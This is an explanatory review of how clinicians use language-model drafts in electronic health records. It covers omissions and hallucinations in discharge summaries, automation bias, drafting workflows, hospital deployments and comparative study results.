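# Drafting with a language model in the electronic health record: clinician review, writing before reading, and automation bias

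## What does it mean to write in a patient's record with a language model?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or clinic writes and keeps patients' records. It holds test results, prescriptions and appointments, as well as a lot of text that doctors, nurses and other clinicians type about each patient. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to write or answer in ordinary language, now draft some of that text. A clinician reads the draft, edits it where needed and signs it, and the signed text becomes part of the record. This arrangement is usually called clinician-in-the-loop, meaning that the model's text takes no effect until a clinician has reviewed, edited or approved it.

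In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 77% used generative AI in 2025, compared with 32% in data from 2024. The most common use, in 73% of hospitals, was the ambient scribe, a tool that records a consultation and drafts the note from the recording. Hospitals also used AI to write messages to patients (42%) and discharge summaries for them (34%). Each hospital answered only yes or no, so the survey gives little idea of how many notes are written with these tools.

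### What clinicians write, and for whom

After an outpatient consultation, a clinician writes a visit note recording what the patient reported, what the examination found and what happens next. In a referral letter, a clinician asks a specialist a question about a patient. Patients also send questions through a portal, the website where they can see parts of their record, and someone at the clinic has to reply. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which sets out the diagnoses, test results, treatment and follow-up. The narrative part, a paragraph or more on what happened between admission and discharge, is called the hospital course.

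The discharge summary matters most for safety, because responsibility for the patient changes hands when it goes out. Its main reader is the primary care physician (in Britain the general practitioner, or GP), who may have no other account of the hospital stay. The key elements listed in *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* include unresolved medical problems, test results that need follow-up and an accurate list of medicines. Physicians interviewed for *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* wanted much the same things in a short to-do list at the top, since they might not have time to read a long document. Patients read these summaries too. *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* explains that US rules require hospitals to make notes available through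 portals, although the notes are full of abbreviations and jargon.

Clinicians did not write discharge summaries especially well before language models. *What makes a "successful" or "unsuccessful" discharge letter* found important information missing from many of them, including some that the assessors had graded successful. GPs interviewed for *How can communication to GPs at hospital discharge be improved* complained that the facts they needed were buried under material they didn't need. A junior doctor in the same interviews worried that a standard template, which was only a form with headings, "implies you don't have to think as much as you should".

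The writing takes so long partly because the doctor first has to search the whole record by hand for the relevant facts, and about 80% of the record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. In *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* (Arab, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2025), observers with stopwatches followed 137 resident doctors (doctors still in training) in British hospitals for about four hours each. The median doctor spent 43.4% of that time on administration and 11.7% on taking histories, examining patients and counselling them. Administration included chasing test results as well as writing, so writing alone took somewhat less time. Doctors with electronic records spent more of their time on administration than doctors with paper ones, 44.1% against 37.3%.

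An American time study cited in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* similarly found that physicians spent 49.2% of their working time on the EHR and desk work and 27.0% face to face with patients. Where departments are short of staff, discharge letters are delayed. *The Discharge Dilemma* reports that one English children's department had a backlog of 505 letters in September 2025, and that an audit of the preceding four months found it had completed 46.5% of its discharge letters within the national 24-hour target. A tool that produces a readable draft in seconds has obvious appeal in such a department.

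### One patient, from admission to discharge

Joan Pettit, an invented patient aged 71, comes to an emergency department on a Monday, short of breath and with swollen ankles. The doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs and orders a CT scan. The scan shows no clot, but it does show fluid, which points to heart failure. The radiologist also describes a 7-millimetre nodule in the right lung and recommends another scan in six months. The hospital admits Pettit to a medical ward, where the team gives her an intravenous diuretic to clear the fluid and switches her to tablets on Wednesday. On the ward round, the senior doctor remarks that the heart failure clinic should see her, but nobody sends the referral. By Friday she is well enough to go home, and a resident who first met her on Thursday has to write the discharge summary.

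The resident clicks a button and a draft appears. It is fluent and mostly right. It correctly covers the breathlessness, the heart failure, the diuretic, the change to tablets and the new list of medicines. But its account of the CT scan mentions only the absence of a clot and omits the nodule. It also lists a follow-up appointment at the heart failure clinic in two weeks, which nobody has made.

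The missing nodule is an omission, a relevant fact that a document should contain but does not. Pettit's GP knows only what the summary contains, so has no reason to order the second scan. Patients often drop out of follow-up this way even when no model is involved. *Development of a Pulmonary Nodule Service and Clinical Pathway* cites a study of 1,000 emergency CT scans of the kind Pettit had, in which 9.9% showed nodules and fewer than a third of those patients received the follow-up that guidelines called for. In the nationwide data of *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, more than 30% of patients with a nodule had no follow-up chest CT within a year, and the risk of lung cancer one year after the nodule diagnosis was 3.6%. A missing sentence can delay diagnosis for the few who have cancer, but it does the other patients no harm, so the hospital rarely learns of the omission.

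The clinic appointment is a hallucination, a statement in the model's text that the patient's record does not support. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, prefer "confabulation", a word clinicians already know. If Pettit's GP reads that the hospital has arranged the clinic, the GP may not refer her. Pettit would then wait for a letter while nobody adjusted her heart medicines, and she could end up back in the emergency department.

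Both kinds of error have appeared in summaries of real visits. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits and told it to add nothing that was not in the doctor's note. Reviewers still counted 11 instances of specialist follow-up reported in the summaries that no one had arranged, including one with both rheumatology and neurology, and eight omissions of imaging. The model dates from 2023, so the counts are a poor guide to current tools, but they show the forms such errors take.

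A model can also invent a much smaller detail than a phantom appointment. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model's summary correctly recorded a diabetes drug and the increase in its dose, but wrongly attributed the increase to worsening control of the disease. The patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown worsening had not yet been done.

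Not every error matters this much. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of staff at a Romanian hospital, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) define an error as clinically relevant if, left uncorrected in the record, it could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. Pettit's draft has two errors that meet this definition.

The resident who checks the draft can catch the appointment error much more easily than the missing nodule. The appointment is in the text, so anyone who wonders about it can look it up. The draft doesn't mention the nodule, so to notice the omission the resident must remember the radiologist's report or open it again, and a draft that reads smoothly gives no particular reason to do so.

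### Automation bias, anchoring and two meanings of "omission"

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues formally define it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software. The resident who signs Pettit's summary after skimming it shows this bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, calls it plausible that fluent prose makes the tendency stronger, but found no study that had tested this directly.

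In the survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues, the 56 staff who regularly used AI estimated that they verified about 70% of its outputs line by line before putting them into the record, and those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less. These estimates are self-reported, come from one hospital, and mostly concern ChatGPT rather than a tool inside the EHR.

Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgement. A colleague's guess or a diagnosis on a referral letter can cause it, as can a language model's draft, and it can persist despite careful checking. If the resident compared every sentence of Pettit's draft with the chart, they would find the false appointment. They might still miss that the draft left out the nodule, because the draft determined which topics they checked. Checking the same sentences more carefully would not help much.

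In the study of documents, an "omission" is a missing fact, but in human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, an "error of omission" is a person's failure to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not prompt them. An "error of commission" is following a machine's wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it.

The human-factors sense comes from aviation. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gave 80 students a simplified flight task with gauges to monitor. Half also had an automated aid that announced events, and they knew that the aid could err and the gauges could not. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92. Over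 all 100 events, though, the group with the aid did slightly better. Skitka and colleagues published the experiment in 1999. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reported that nearly all the pilots in a simulator shut down an engine in response to a false fire alert, which they later said was insufficient grounds for doing so. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research, linked both kinds of error to how people allocate attention, and found them among experts as well as novices.

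Medicine has the same problem and has adopted the same terms for it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients with software that was meant to warn them of mistakes. The study defined errors of omission as prescribing errors that the students failed to detect. Compared with no software, correct software reduced these errors (by 38.3% in the simplest scenarios) and incorrect software increased them (by 33.3%).

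Pettit's case can involve both senses of omission. The draft lacks the nodule, which is an omission in the document. If the resident relies on the draft to include whatever matters and signs without adding the nodule, that is an error of omission in the human-factors sense. The resident avoids this error by noticing the gap and filling it. A resident who writes the whole summary unaided could also forget the nodule, leaving the same gap in the record without any automation bias. Counting missing facts in finished documents is therefore not enough to measure automation bias. That requires comparing what clinicians do with and without a draft.

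### Reading first and writing first

In a read-first workflow, the clinician reads the model's draft or advice before writing anything, then edits it. Nearly every drafting tool works this way, because these tools save clinicians work by writing for them. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, tested a typical example at Kyoto University Hospital, where physicians generated a draft discharge summary or referral from a simulated record, then reviewed and edited it before submitting. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* recommends the same sequence for a routine referral, in which the model fills in the history and medicines, and the physician checks them, adds the exact question for the specialist and signs. Replies to patients can also follow this sequence, as at a Dutch hospital described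 in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, where the EHR produced a draft from the patient's message and selected facts in the chart.

In a write-first workflow, the clinician writes a draft or records a judgement before seeing the model's output, then revises. Pettit's resident would go through the chart, write a hospital course or perhaps only a list of what the GP must know, and then open the model's version and compare. If the resident found the nodule in the chart, it would get into the summary even if the model had left it out. The false appointment would stand out because the resident had not written it. The drawback is that the resident does much of the work the tool was supposed to remove, on a Friday afternoon with other patients waiting to go home.

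Some doctors say they already work in this order when they think about a diagnosis. GP trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically described forming their own ideas before they consulted a model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Interviews record what people believe about their habits, so they can't establish whether the trainee succeeds. The example also concerns diagnostic advice rather than a document.

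That difference matters because much of the best research on order comes from diagnosis. In those studies, a clinician gives an answer, sees the machine's and may then change their mind, and researchers can usually mark the final answer right or wrong. A discharge summary instead contains dozens of facts, any of which may be missing or false, so a doctor can be right about the heart failure and still forget the nodule. Results about diagnosis may also hold for documents, but researchers need to show that they do.

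The central question is whether clinicians who write before they read the model's draft sign documents with fewer omissions and fewer statements the model made up, and how much of their time writing first takes.

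## How does a draft get from the chart to the signed note?

With most drafting tools, the clinician opens the tool, software selects parts of the chart, the model writes a draft, and the text appears on the screen. The clinician then edits or discards the draft and signs the final version. A fact can be lost at any step, and the mention of Joan Pettit's nodule could have been lost at several.

### From opening the tool to signing the note

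A clinician usually opens the tool from inside the patient's chart, with a button, a toolbar or a side panel, and gets a draft based on the chart at that moment. Some systems prepare the text in advance. Epic, whose EHR software ran in more than 42% of American acute care hospitals in 2024 according to MedTech Dive, has a feature that does this for clinic visits. Hackensack Meridian Health's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026) tells the group's staff that the feature summarises notes from a patient's past visits 36 hours before the next appointment. A letter that arrives the evening before the visit will be missing unless the system refreshes the summary. Similarly, if Pettit's discharge summary were drafted overnight and a blood test on Friday morning showed that the diuretic had lowered her potassium, the draft would still give Thursday's normal value.

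Software then selects the text that the model will receive. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once. The Epic tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which UC San Diego Health used, had a context window of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, including the summary. The tool drew on discharge summaries and the notes of emergency and outpatient physicians, but not on radiology reports, so Pettit's nodule would have reached the model only if a physician had mentioned it in one of those documents.

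That tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models accept far more text, but hospitals still limit what they send. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout, a search tool at Duke University, used to offer the whole record and now goes back at most two years. Other tools restrict the type of document. When the emergency physicians have not consulted a specialist, the Korean tool in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* drafts a note from only the initial emergency record and the prescription list.

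A tool can also filter notes by length. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes an Epic tool at NYU Langone Health that used only notes of more than 500 characters. This probably removes a lot of clutter, but it would also remove a short message such as "Radiology rang: lung nodule, repeat CT in six months".

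The NYU tool then wrote the hospital course in stages, because models in 2023 could not process a whole admission at once. GPT-3.5 summarised each note. GPT-4 combined the summaries for each day, described what had changed from day to day, and wrote the hospital course from those descriptions. If the first summary of a note left out a fact, the later stages could recover it only from another note. Small and colleagues found that these summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order, and they say newer models with longer context windows make this workaround unnecessary.

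The instructions to the model also affect the draft. NYU's team spent six weeks refining a prompt that asked for a hospital course that was complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation. Completeness and concision can conflict. In an admission for heart failure, for example, a small nodule found on a scan done for another reason could easily be mistaken for unnecessary detail.

A draft may include links to its sources. NYU and Epic added citations to the hospital course after the study, and in Scout, clicking a citation opens the note or test result behind the statement. Links would make the false clinic appointment in Pettit's draft quicker to check, but they wouldn't help a clinician notice the missing nodule, because only statements that appear in the draft have links.

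The clinician now accepts, edits or discards the text. An Epic executive told MedTech Dive that the company requires clinicians to review note drafts and suggested orders. A doctor at Fraser Health in Canada, which uses a discharge tool from the EHR supplier Meditech, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that staff "always check and edit the information before it is finalized". Both statements describe what clinicians are supposed to do, but neither measures how carefully they do it.

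Edits to the note can also come too late. *AI Capabilities in DAX Copilot for Epic*, Microsoft's guide to its ambient scribe, tells users to finish all recordings and manual edits before they ask for a referral letter or a patient summary. A doctor who corrects the note after generating the letter may send the letter with the original mistake.

Finally, the clinician signs the note, and the system may log the draft and the changes. The log shows which sentences the clinician left alone, but not whether the clinician checked them. It also doesn't show why the clinician made each change, which is a problem for developers who want to train models on these edits. *Actionable Feedback (2026)* notes that a clinician may add a fact, such as a laboratory result, that appears nowhere in the notes the model received. A model trained to reproduce the edited summary from those notes alone could learn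 to invent plausible results. The paper proposes classifying each edit and undoing those the model could not have made from its sources before training on the rest. No public collection of real clinician edits existed, so the researchers used partly synthetic ones.

### Stanford's ChatEHR

Stanford Medicine's first secure chat tool was a separate website, so clinicians had to copy text out of the chart and paste it in. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, ChatEHR, which opens in a tab inside the EHR and loads the patient's record directly. The clinician selects data sources and a time range, then types a question. In two-thirds of sessions, the clinician left out at least one available type of data, knowingly or not.

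The model has standing instructions to answer only from the selected material. If the answer isn't there, the model should tell the user that the record may not contain it or that it may fall outside the chosen period. A clinician who asks about lung nodules could get this useful warning. One who asks for a summary of the admission probably would not, because the model can leave the nodule out and still produce a summary.

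According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), ChatEHR's developers first used a reporting database that updated once a night, so the model lacked the day's results. They then tried to combine it with live messages from the hospital's systems, but keeping the two sources consistent proved too complicated. ChatEHR now fetches data in near real time through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. If a record is too long for the model, the software splits it into pieces, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the answers. Every request goes through a single Stanford-run gateway that controls access and keeps the logs.

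Giving a model broad access to the record can help it recover facts, though it can also cause it to lose them. In one case from the pilot, almost 70 tissue stains on a lymph node biopsy had not produced a firm diagnosis. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, and the pathologists used it to identify the cancer. This is a single user's account, but it shows why a clinician might want a model to search records that nobody has time to read.

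Stanford uses the same platform for chat and for what it calls automations, which run a fixed prompt on a fixed selection of data. It had seven in routine use. *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) describes one that searches notes for signs of infection after surgery and passes possible cases to quality specialists. Stanford designed it to flag many patients so that it misses few, and aims for reviewers to confirm infection in about one in ten of the flagged patients.

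Because the task never changes, developers can test an automation on records that clinicians have labelled, and repeat the test whenever they change the model. But a fixed task doesn't guarantee a usable draft. In two early pilots, two-thirds of the summaries prepared for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight of the shift summaries drafted for nurses was usable.

Chat is harder to test because users can ask for anything, so Stanford requires training before it gives clinicians access. The training video covers the main features, gives advice on writing prompts and stresses that users must verify the answers. Of 114 users who answered a survey, 99 said the video had prepared them. This measures satisfaction but doesn't show whether they went on to verify the answers.

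After the launch in September 2025, only about 5% of users rated any answers, so Shah and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the summaries from a 10% sample of conversations with passages from the patients' records. The 719 summaries averaged 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half had one such error or none. In the pilot, typical errors involved the order of events, numerical values and who had done what.

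The check looks in the record for support for the statements in a summary, so it cannot count omissions. A summary that left out Pettit's nodule could get a perfect score. Shah and colleagues also warn that clinicians may verify less as they get used to the tool, and suggest tracking how often they open the source documents. At the time, ChatEHR did not yet link its statements to their sources, but Stanford planned to add links.

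### The assistant at Saint-Luc in Brussels

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, also put a chat assistant inside Epic, but it runs the model on its own server. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel report in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that the hospital bought a $400,000 machine for this and other AI projects and installed Qwen3-235B, a model with freely downloadable weights. No patient data leaves the hospital's infrastructure. When a clinician opens the assistant, Epic passes on the user's and patient's identities, and the assistant can retrieve only what that user is already allowed to see.

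The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation: software looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. The prompt always includes facts such as the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and immunisations, each with its entry date. The software then takes the list of signed documents, removes letters to the patient and documents with little information, and adds at most 20 of the rest, stopping when it reaches 50,000 characters. Notes that colleagues have written but not yet signed are therefore left out.

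For care outside the hospital, the assistant searches a regional network and takes the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation reports and imaging reports. Griot and colleagues justify the cut-off by assuming that discharge letters contain everything a clinician needs to understand the patient's history. The studies of discharge letters above found that many do not. If Pettit's summary were sent without mentioning the nodule, an assistant that relied on it at her next admission could repeat the omission, and the second document would seem to confirm the first.

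Clinicians can choose which sources the assistant uses and see which documents it has retrieved. Each answer comes with a list of sources and links that open the originals in the EHR. Before releasing a new model to everyone, the hospital tests it on standard tasks and has a group of experienced clinicians try it in their own work.

In the pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties used the assistant for a month. They rated 47 answers, 25 of them positively. The most common reason they gave for a negative rating was an omission, which they cited six times. They cited a hallucination once, when the model wrote that the team was considering palliative care. The physician noted that this was true but that nobody had put it in the record.

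At least one of the omissions came from retrieval. A physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports. The hospital's system had not indexed the pathology results correctly, so the model could not have summarised them. The physician caught the gap because they knew the reports existed. The ratings cover only errors that users noticed and reported, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate, and omissions are probably the most undercounted.

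The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, about a fifth of which were for writing notes. Users now rated fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues concluded that voluntary feedback is not enough to supervise a tool in routine use, and proposed checking samples of conversations or having a second model look for unsafe answers.

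### What Epic and OpenAI now offer

Hospitals no longer have to build such tools themselves. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* lists summaries of past notes with references to the originals, summaries of hospital stays for discharge, end-of-shift notes for nurses, and an assistant that shortens or simplifies text. Epic's ambient scribe, AI Charting, also prepares orders for the clinician to approve. Another feature extracts recommended follow-up from radiology reports. This would suit Pettit's case well, since it looks for the second scan directly, whether or not a summary mentions it.

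Epic is also adding chat and visit preparation. In March 2026 it began a pilot at Tampa General Hospital that lets doctors ask questions about the chart aloud (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). Its newer Ergo Visit includes a summary of the patient's record before the appointment and was live at Ochsner Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*.

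On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* that hospitals could bring Epic data into ChatGPT or, in some installations, place ChatGPT within the EHR's layout. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, clinicians sign in with their own Epic accounts and the connection is read-only, so ChatGPT can't use it to change the record, place an order or send a message to a patient. A clinician who drafts a note this way has to move the text into the record another way, and can revise it both in ChatGPT and in the record.

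### Four orders of work

Most of these tools follow the read-first order, in which the model drafts from the selected parts of the chart and the clinician edits. For example, Epic's assistant drafts comments for patients on their test results at the Texas hospital group Memorial Hermann (2026). A doctor who opens a cholesterol result might find a comment already there, change the sentence about diet and send it. The doctor can look at the numbers first, but this order doesn't require it.

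Alternatively, the clinician jots down notes and the model expands them. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*, an Epic physician says clinicians can ask the software to "turn shorthand into paragraphs". Pettit's resident might type "CT no clot, 7 mm nodule R lung, repeat 6 months. Heart failure, diuretic now tablets. HF clinic." The resident has then chosen the contents before seeing the model's prose. If the model receives only this shorthand, it cannot supply a fact the resident forgot, but it can still misread "HF clinic" as an appointment when the resident meant that someone should make a referral. Physicians in Brussels gave the assistant chart data along with their shorthand, which lets the model fill gaps but also gives it more to get wrong. This order falls between read-first and write-first, because the clinician selects the contents and the model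 does most of the writing.

In a third arrangement, which clinics in Kenya and Nigeria have used, the clinician writes and the model comments. The model receives the clinician's text, with or without the rest of the chart, and the clinician sees its comments only after writing. If the resident forgets the nodule when writing Pettit's hospital course, a model with access to the radiology report could point out that the summary doesn't mention the recommended scan. If the model received only the resident's text, it couldn't detect the omission, and the resident might take the absence of comments as a sign that nothing was missing.

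The clinician and the model can also work from the chart independently and compare their versions once both have finished. The resident might list what Pettit's GP needs to do while the model makes its own list. If only the resident's list includes the nodule and only the model's includes a low potassium result from that morning, the comparison brings up both. Comparing two short lists is quick, but comparing two pages of prose is slow because the same fact may appear in different words and in a different place. Matching lists can still be incomplete. If the resident and the model both relied on an admission note that never mentioned the nodule, both lists would omit it and the comparison would not reveal the omission.

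## Do model drafts leave out less than clinicians do?

Unedited model drafts were more complete than doctors' own summaries in comparisons from London and Seoul, but less complete in comparisons from San Francisco and the Netherlands. Most of these studies compare only the unedited draft with the clinician's own text. A hospital that uses a drafting tool sends out the draft after a clinician has edited it, and only a few studies have tested edited drafts.

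### Unedited drafts against doctors' own summaries

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives the most detailed count of errors. Researchers had GPT-4 Turbo use the notes from 100 hospital stays of three to six days to write the narrative part of each discharge summary. Twenty-two attending physicians (doctors who have finished training) compared these narratives with the ones the patients' own doctors had written, without knowing which was which. Those who worked in hospitals also checked both texts against the full set of notes and listed every inaccuracy, omission and hallucination they found.

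The model's narratives averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' 1.82. Most of the gap came from omissions, which averaged 1.75 per narrative for the model and 0.86 for the physicians. Hallucinations were rare in both. They were slightly more common in the physicians' narratives (0.31 per narrative, compared with 0.23 for the model), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may also have been true, since a doctor can know something about a patient that nobody wrote down.

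Reviewers also scored each error for potential harm from 0 to 7. The model's errors and the physicians' were similarly harmful on average, but the model made more of them, so its narratives scored higher for harm overall (0.84 against 0.36 for the physicians'). Both averages fall below 1, the score for mild distress or inconvenience. Eleven errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Six were in the model's narratives and five in the physicians', and ten of the eleven were omissions.

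A Dutch academic hospital found a similar pattern in April 2025 with a tool inside its EHR. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from several departments. The median completeness score was 4.50 out of 5 for the model's drafts and 5.00 for the physicians' summaries. Correctness was about the same, the drafts were more concise, and the total scores did not differ. The two clinicians reviewing each pair both trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The completeness gap was smaller in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study of the notes that emergency doctors write for the team taking over a patient. The model's notes averaged 4.00 and the physicians' 4.16.

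In the London study, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026), the results instead favored the model. GPT-4o mini wrote summaries for about half of 1,294 past hospital stays, and the researchers kept the clinicians' original summaries for the rest. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them blind. They approved 92% of the model's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians', according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*.

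Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, also reports that the doctors rated the model's summaries higher for completeness. They gave 26.2% of the model's summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the section on plans and requested actions, where Joan Pettit's second scan would belong, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. Despite the headline, no doctor used these drafts to discharge a patient. The stays dated from 2022 and 2023, and half lasted three days or less, so the records were probably fairly short.

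A stronger model probably doesn't explain why the London and San Francisco results differ, because GPT-4o mini is a small, cheap model. The prompt may have helped, since clinicians helped to design it and researchers had developed template prompts on 43 admissions in the earlier Imperial study, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. The quality of the clinicians' summaries probably mattered at least as much, because a model can leave out a fair amount and still produce a better summary than a hurried clinician. The London reviewers wanted more than minor changes to 30% of the clinicians' summaries, whereas the UCSF reviewers gave the physicians' narratives 4.13 out of 5 for comprehensiveness.

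### What Stanford's doctors found missing

Stanford tested a tool, MedAgentBrief, that drafts the hospital course while the patient is still in hospital. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a draft from the admission history and the latest note, revises the draft against the other notes in date order, then checks for hallucinations and links each statement to its source. The tool emailed new drafts every night to the 11 attending physicians of a general medicine unit, who could use, edit or ignore them. Over ten weeks in 2025, the physicians used some of the text in 57% of 384 discharges.

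TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the physicians commented on 100 unedited drafts and noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators reviewed it and decided it posed no risk.

In most omissions, the draft left out a discharge plan for a stable chronic condition, failed to convey that a diagnosis was uncertain, or mentioned a detail without enough emphasis. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives some of the causes. Some events happened after the tool had written the overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes it read. In other cases the model had the fact but did not treat it as important.

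The true share of drafts with omissions may well be higher than 25%, because physicians could report only the gaps they noticed. They also commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so the count includes few of the worst drafts if physicians left those unused. However, these physicians knew their patients, unlike reviewers who work from old charts. The pilot didn't compare the drafts with summaries that physicians wrote alone, so it can't show whether the drafts left out more or less. Physicians saved little time. Their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but there was no control group.

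Users of the chart-summary tool at UC San Diego Health also complained about missing information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments, and they reported missing information more often than hallucinations. Still, in one serious hallucination, the model changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe".

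### Drafts after editing

At NYU, Small and colleagues tested whether residents could turn drafts into good hospital courses under time pressure. For 100 general medicine admissions in December 2023, they took the Epic tool's draft and the hospital course that the patient's team had written. Ten residents spent ten minutes on each chart and then had three minutes to improve each version, without knowing its source. Eight attending physicians compared the edited pairs on a scale from −10 (strongly favouring the physicians' version) to 10 (strongly favouring the model's).

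The edited drafts were more complete, by an average of 3.00 points, but had slightly more confabulations, by 0.98 points. The attendings saw no difference in confabulations in 129 of 200 comparisons and preferred the physicians' version in 52, usually only slightly. The attendings attributed many of the confabulations to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. Overall quality did not differ. On average, the residents had changed 31.5% of each draft and 44.8% of each physician's text.

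These results don't show how editing affected omissions, because the attendings never rated the unedited drafts. Residents may have added missing facts or removed facts that were in the drafts. The study compared two starting points for editing, and no one wrote a hospital course from scratch, so it doesn't show how editing compares with writing. At least one author worked for Epic, which makes the tool.

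Small and colleagues acknowledge that the time limits could also have inflated the number of errors. In a commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) agree that some time pressure is realistic, but suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart may not have been enough to detect subtle errors. A resident who had looked after Pettit since Monday might remember the nodule, while one who had never met her would have to find it in the chart within ten minutes. But residents do sometimes discharge patients they hardly know, so the limits are not absurd.

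In Kyoto, Takayama and colleagues compared all three kinds of text. They randomised 21 doctors in an eye department, of whom 17 took part. Eight edited drafts and nine wrote alone, each producing a discharge summary and a referral for six simulated patients. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model chosen for its speed, produced the drafts by extracting facts from the record and putting them into a template. The doctors who wrote alone had the same template without the facts.

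In a blinded review, eye specialists gave an average of 7.8 out of 10 to the edited summaries, 6.9 to those doctors wrote alone, and 6.0 to the unedited drafts. For referrals, the scores were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3. The edited documents scored higher than those written alone in nearly all of six quality domains, one of which was how comprehensively the document reported the record. But when the analysis accounted for each doctor having written several documents, only the advantage for referrals was statistically significant. A single specialist rated each case, and two of the raters had written the simulated records. Editing summaries took about a minute less than writing them, and editing referrals took about a minute more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

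In a Seoul study, physicians rated a model's draft discharge notes as more complete than notes written by hand, but editing made the drafts slightly less complete. For *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 patients by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same patients in a different order. The model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run inside the hospital, and the researchers had trained it further on 592 of the hospital's own discharge cases. Three other emergency physicians rated the texts side by side without knowing which was which. For completeness, they gave the handwritten notes 4.03 out of 5, the drafts 4.34 and the edited notes 4.23, so editing removed about a third of the drafts' advantage over the handwritten notes.

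Editing also lowered correctness from 4.45 to 4.38 and raised conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23. These are small changes. Each rater saw the same draft repeatedly, once for every physician who had edited it, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the first rating of each case. In that analysis, the edited notes were still more concise but no longer significantly less complete or less correct than the drafts.

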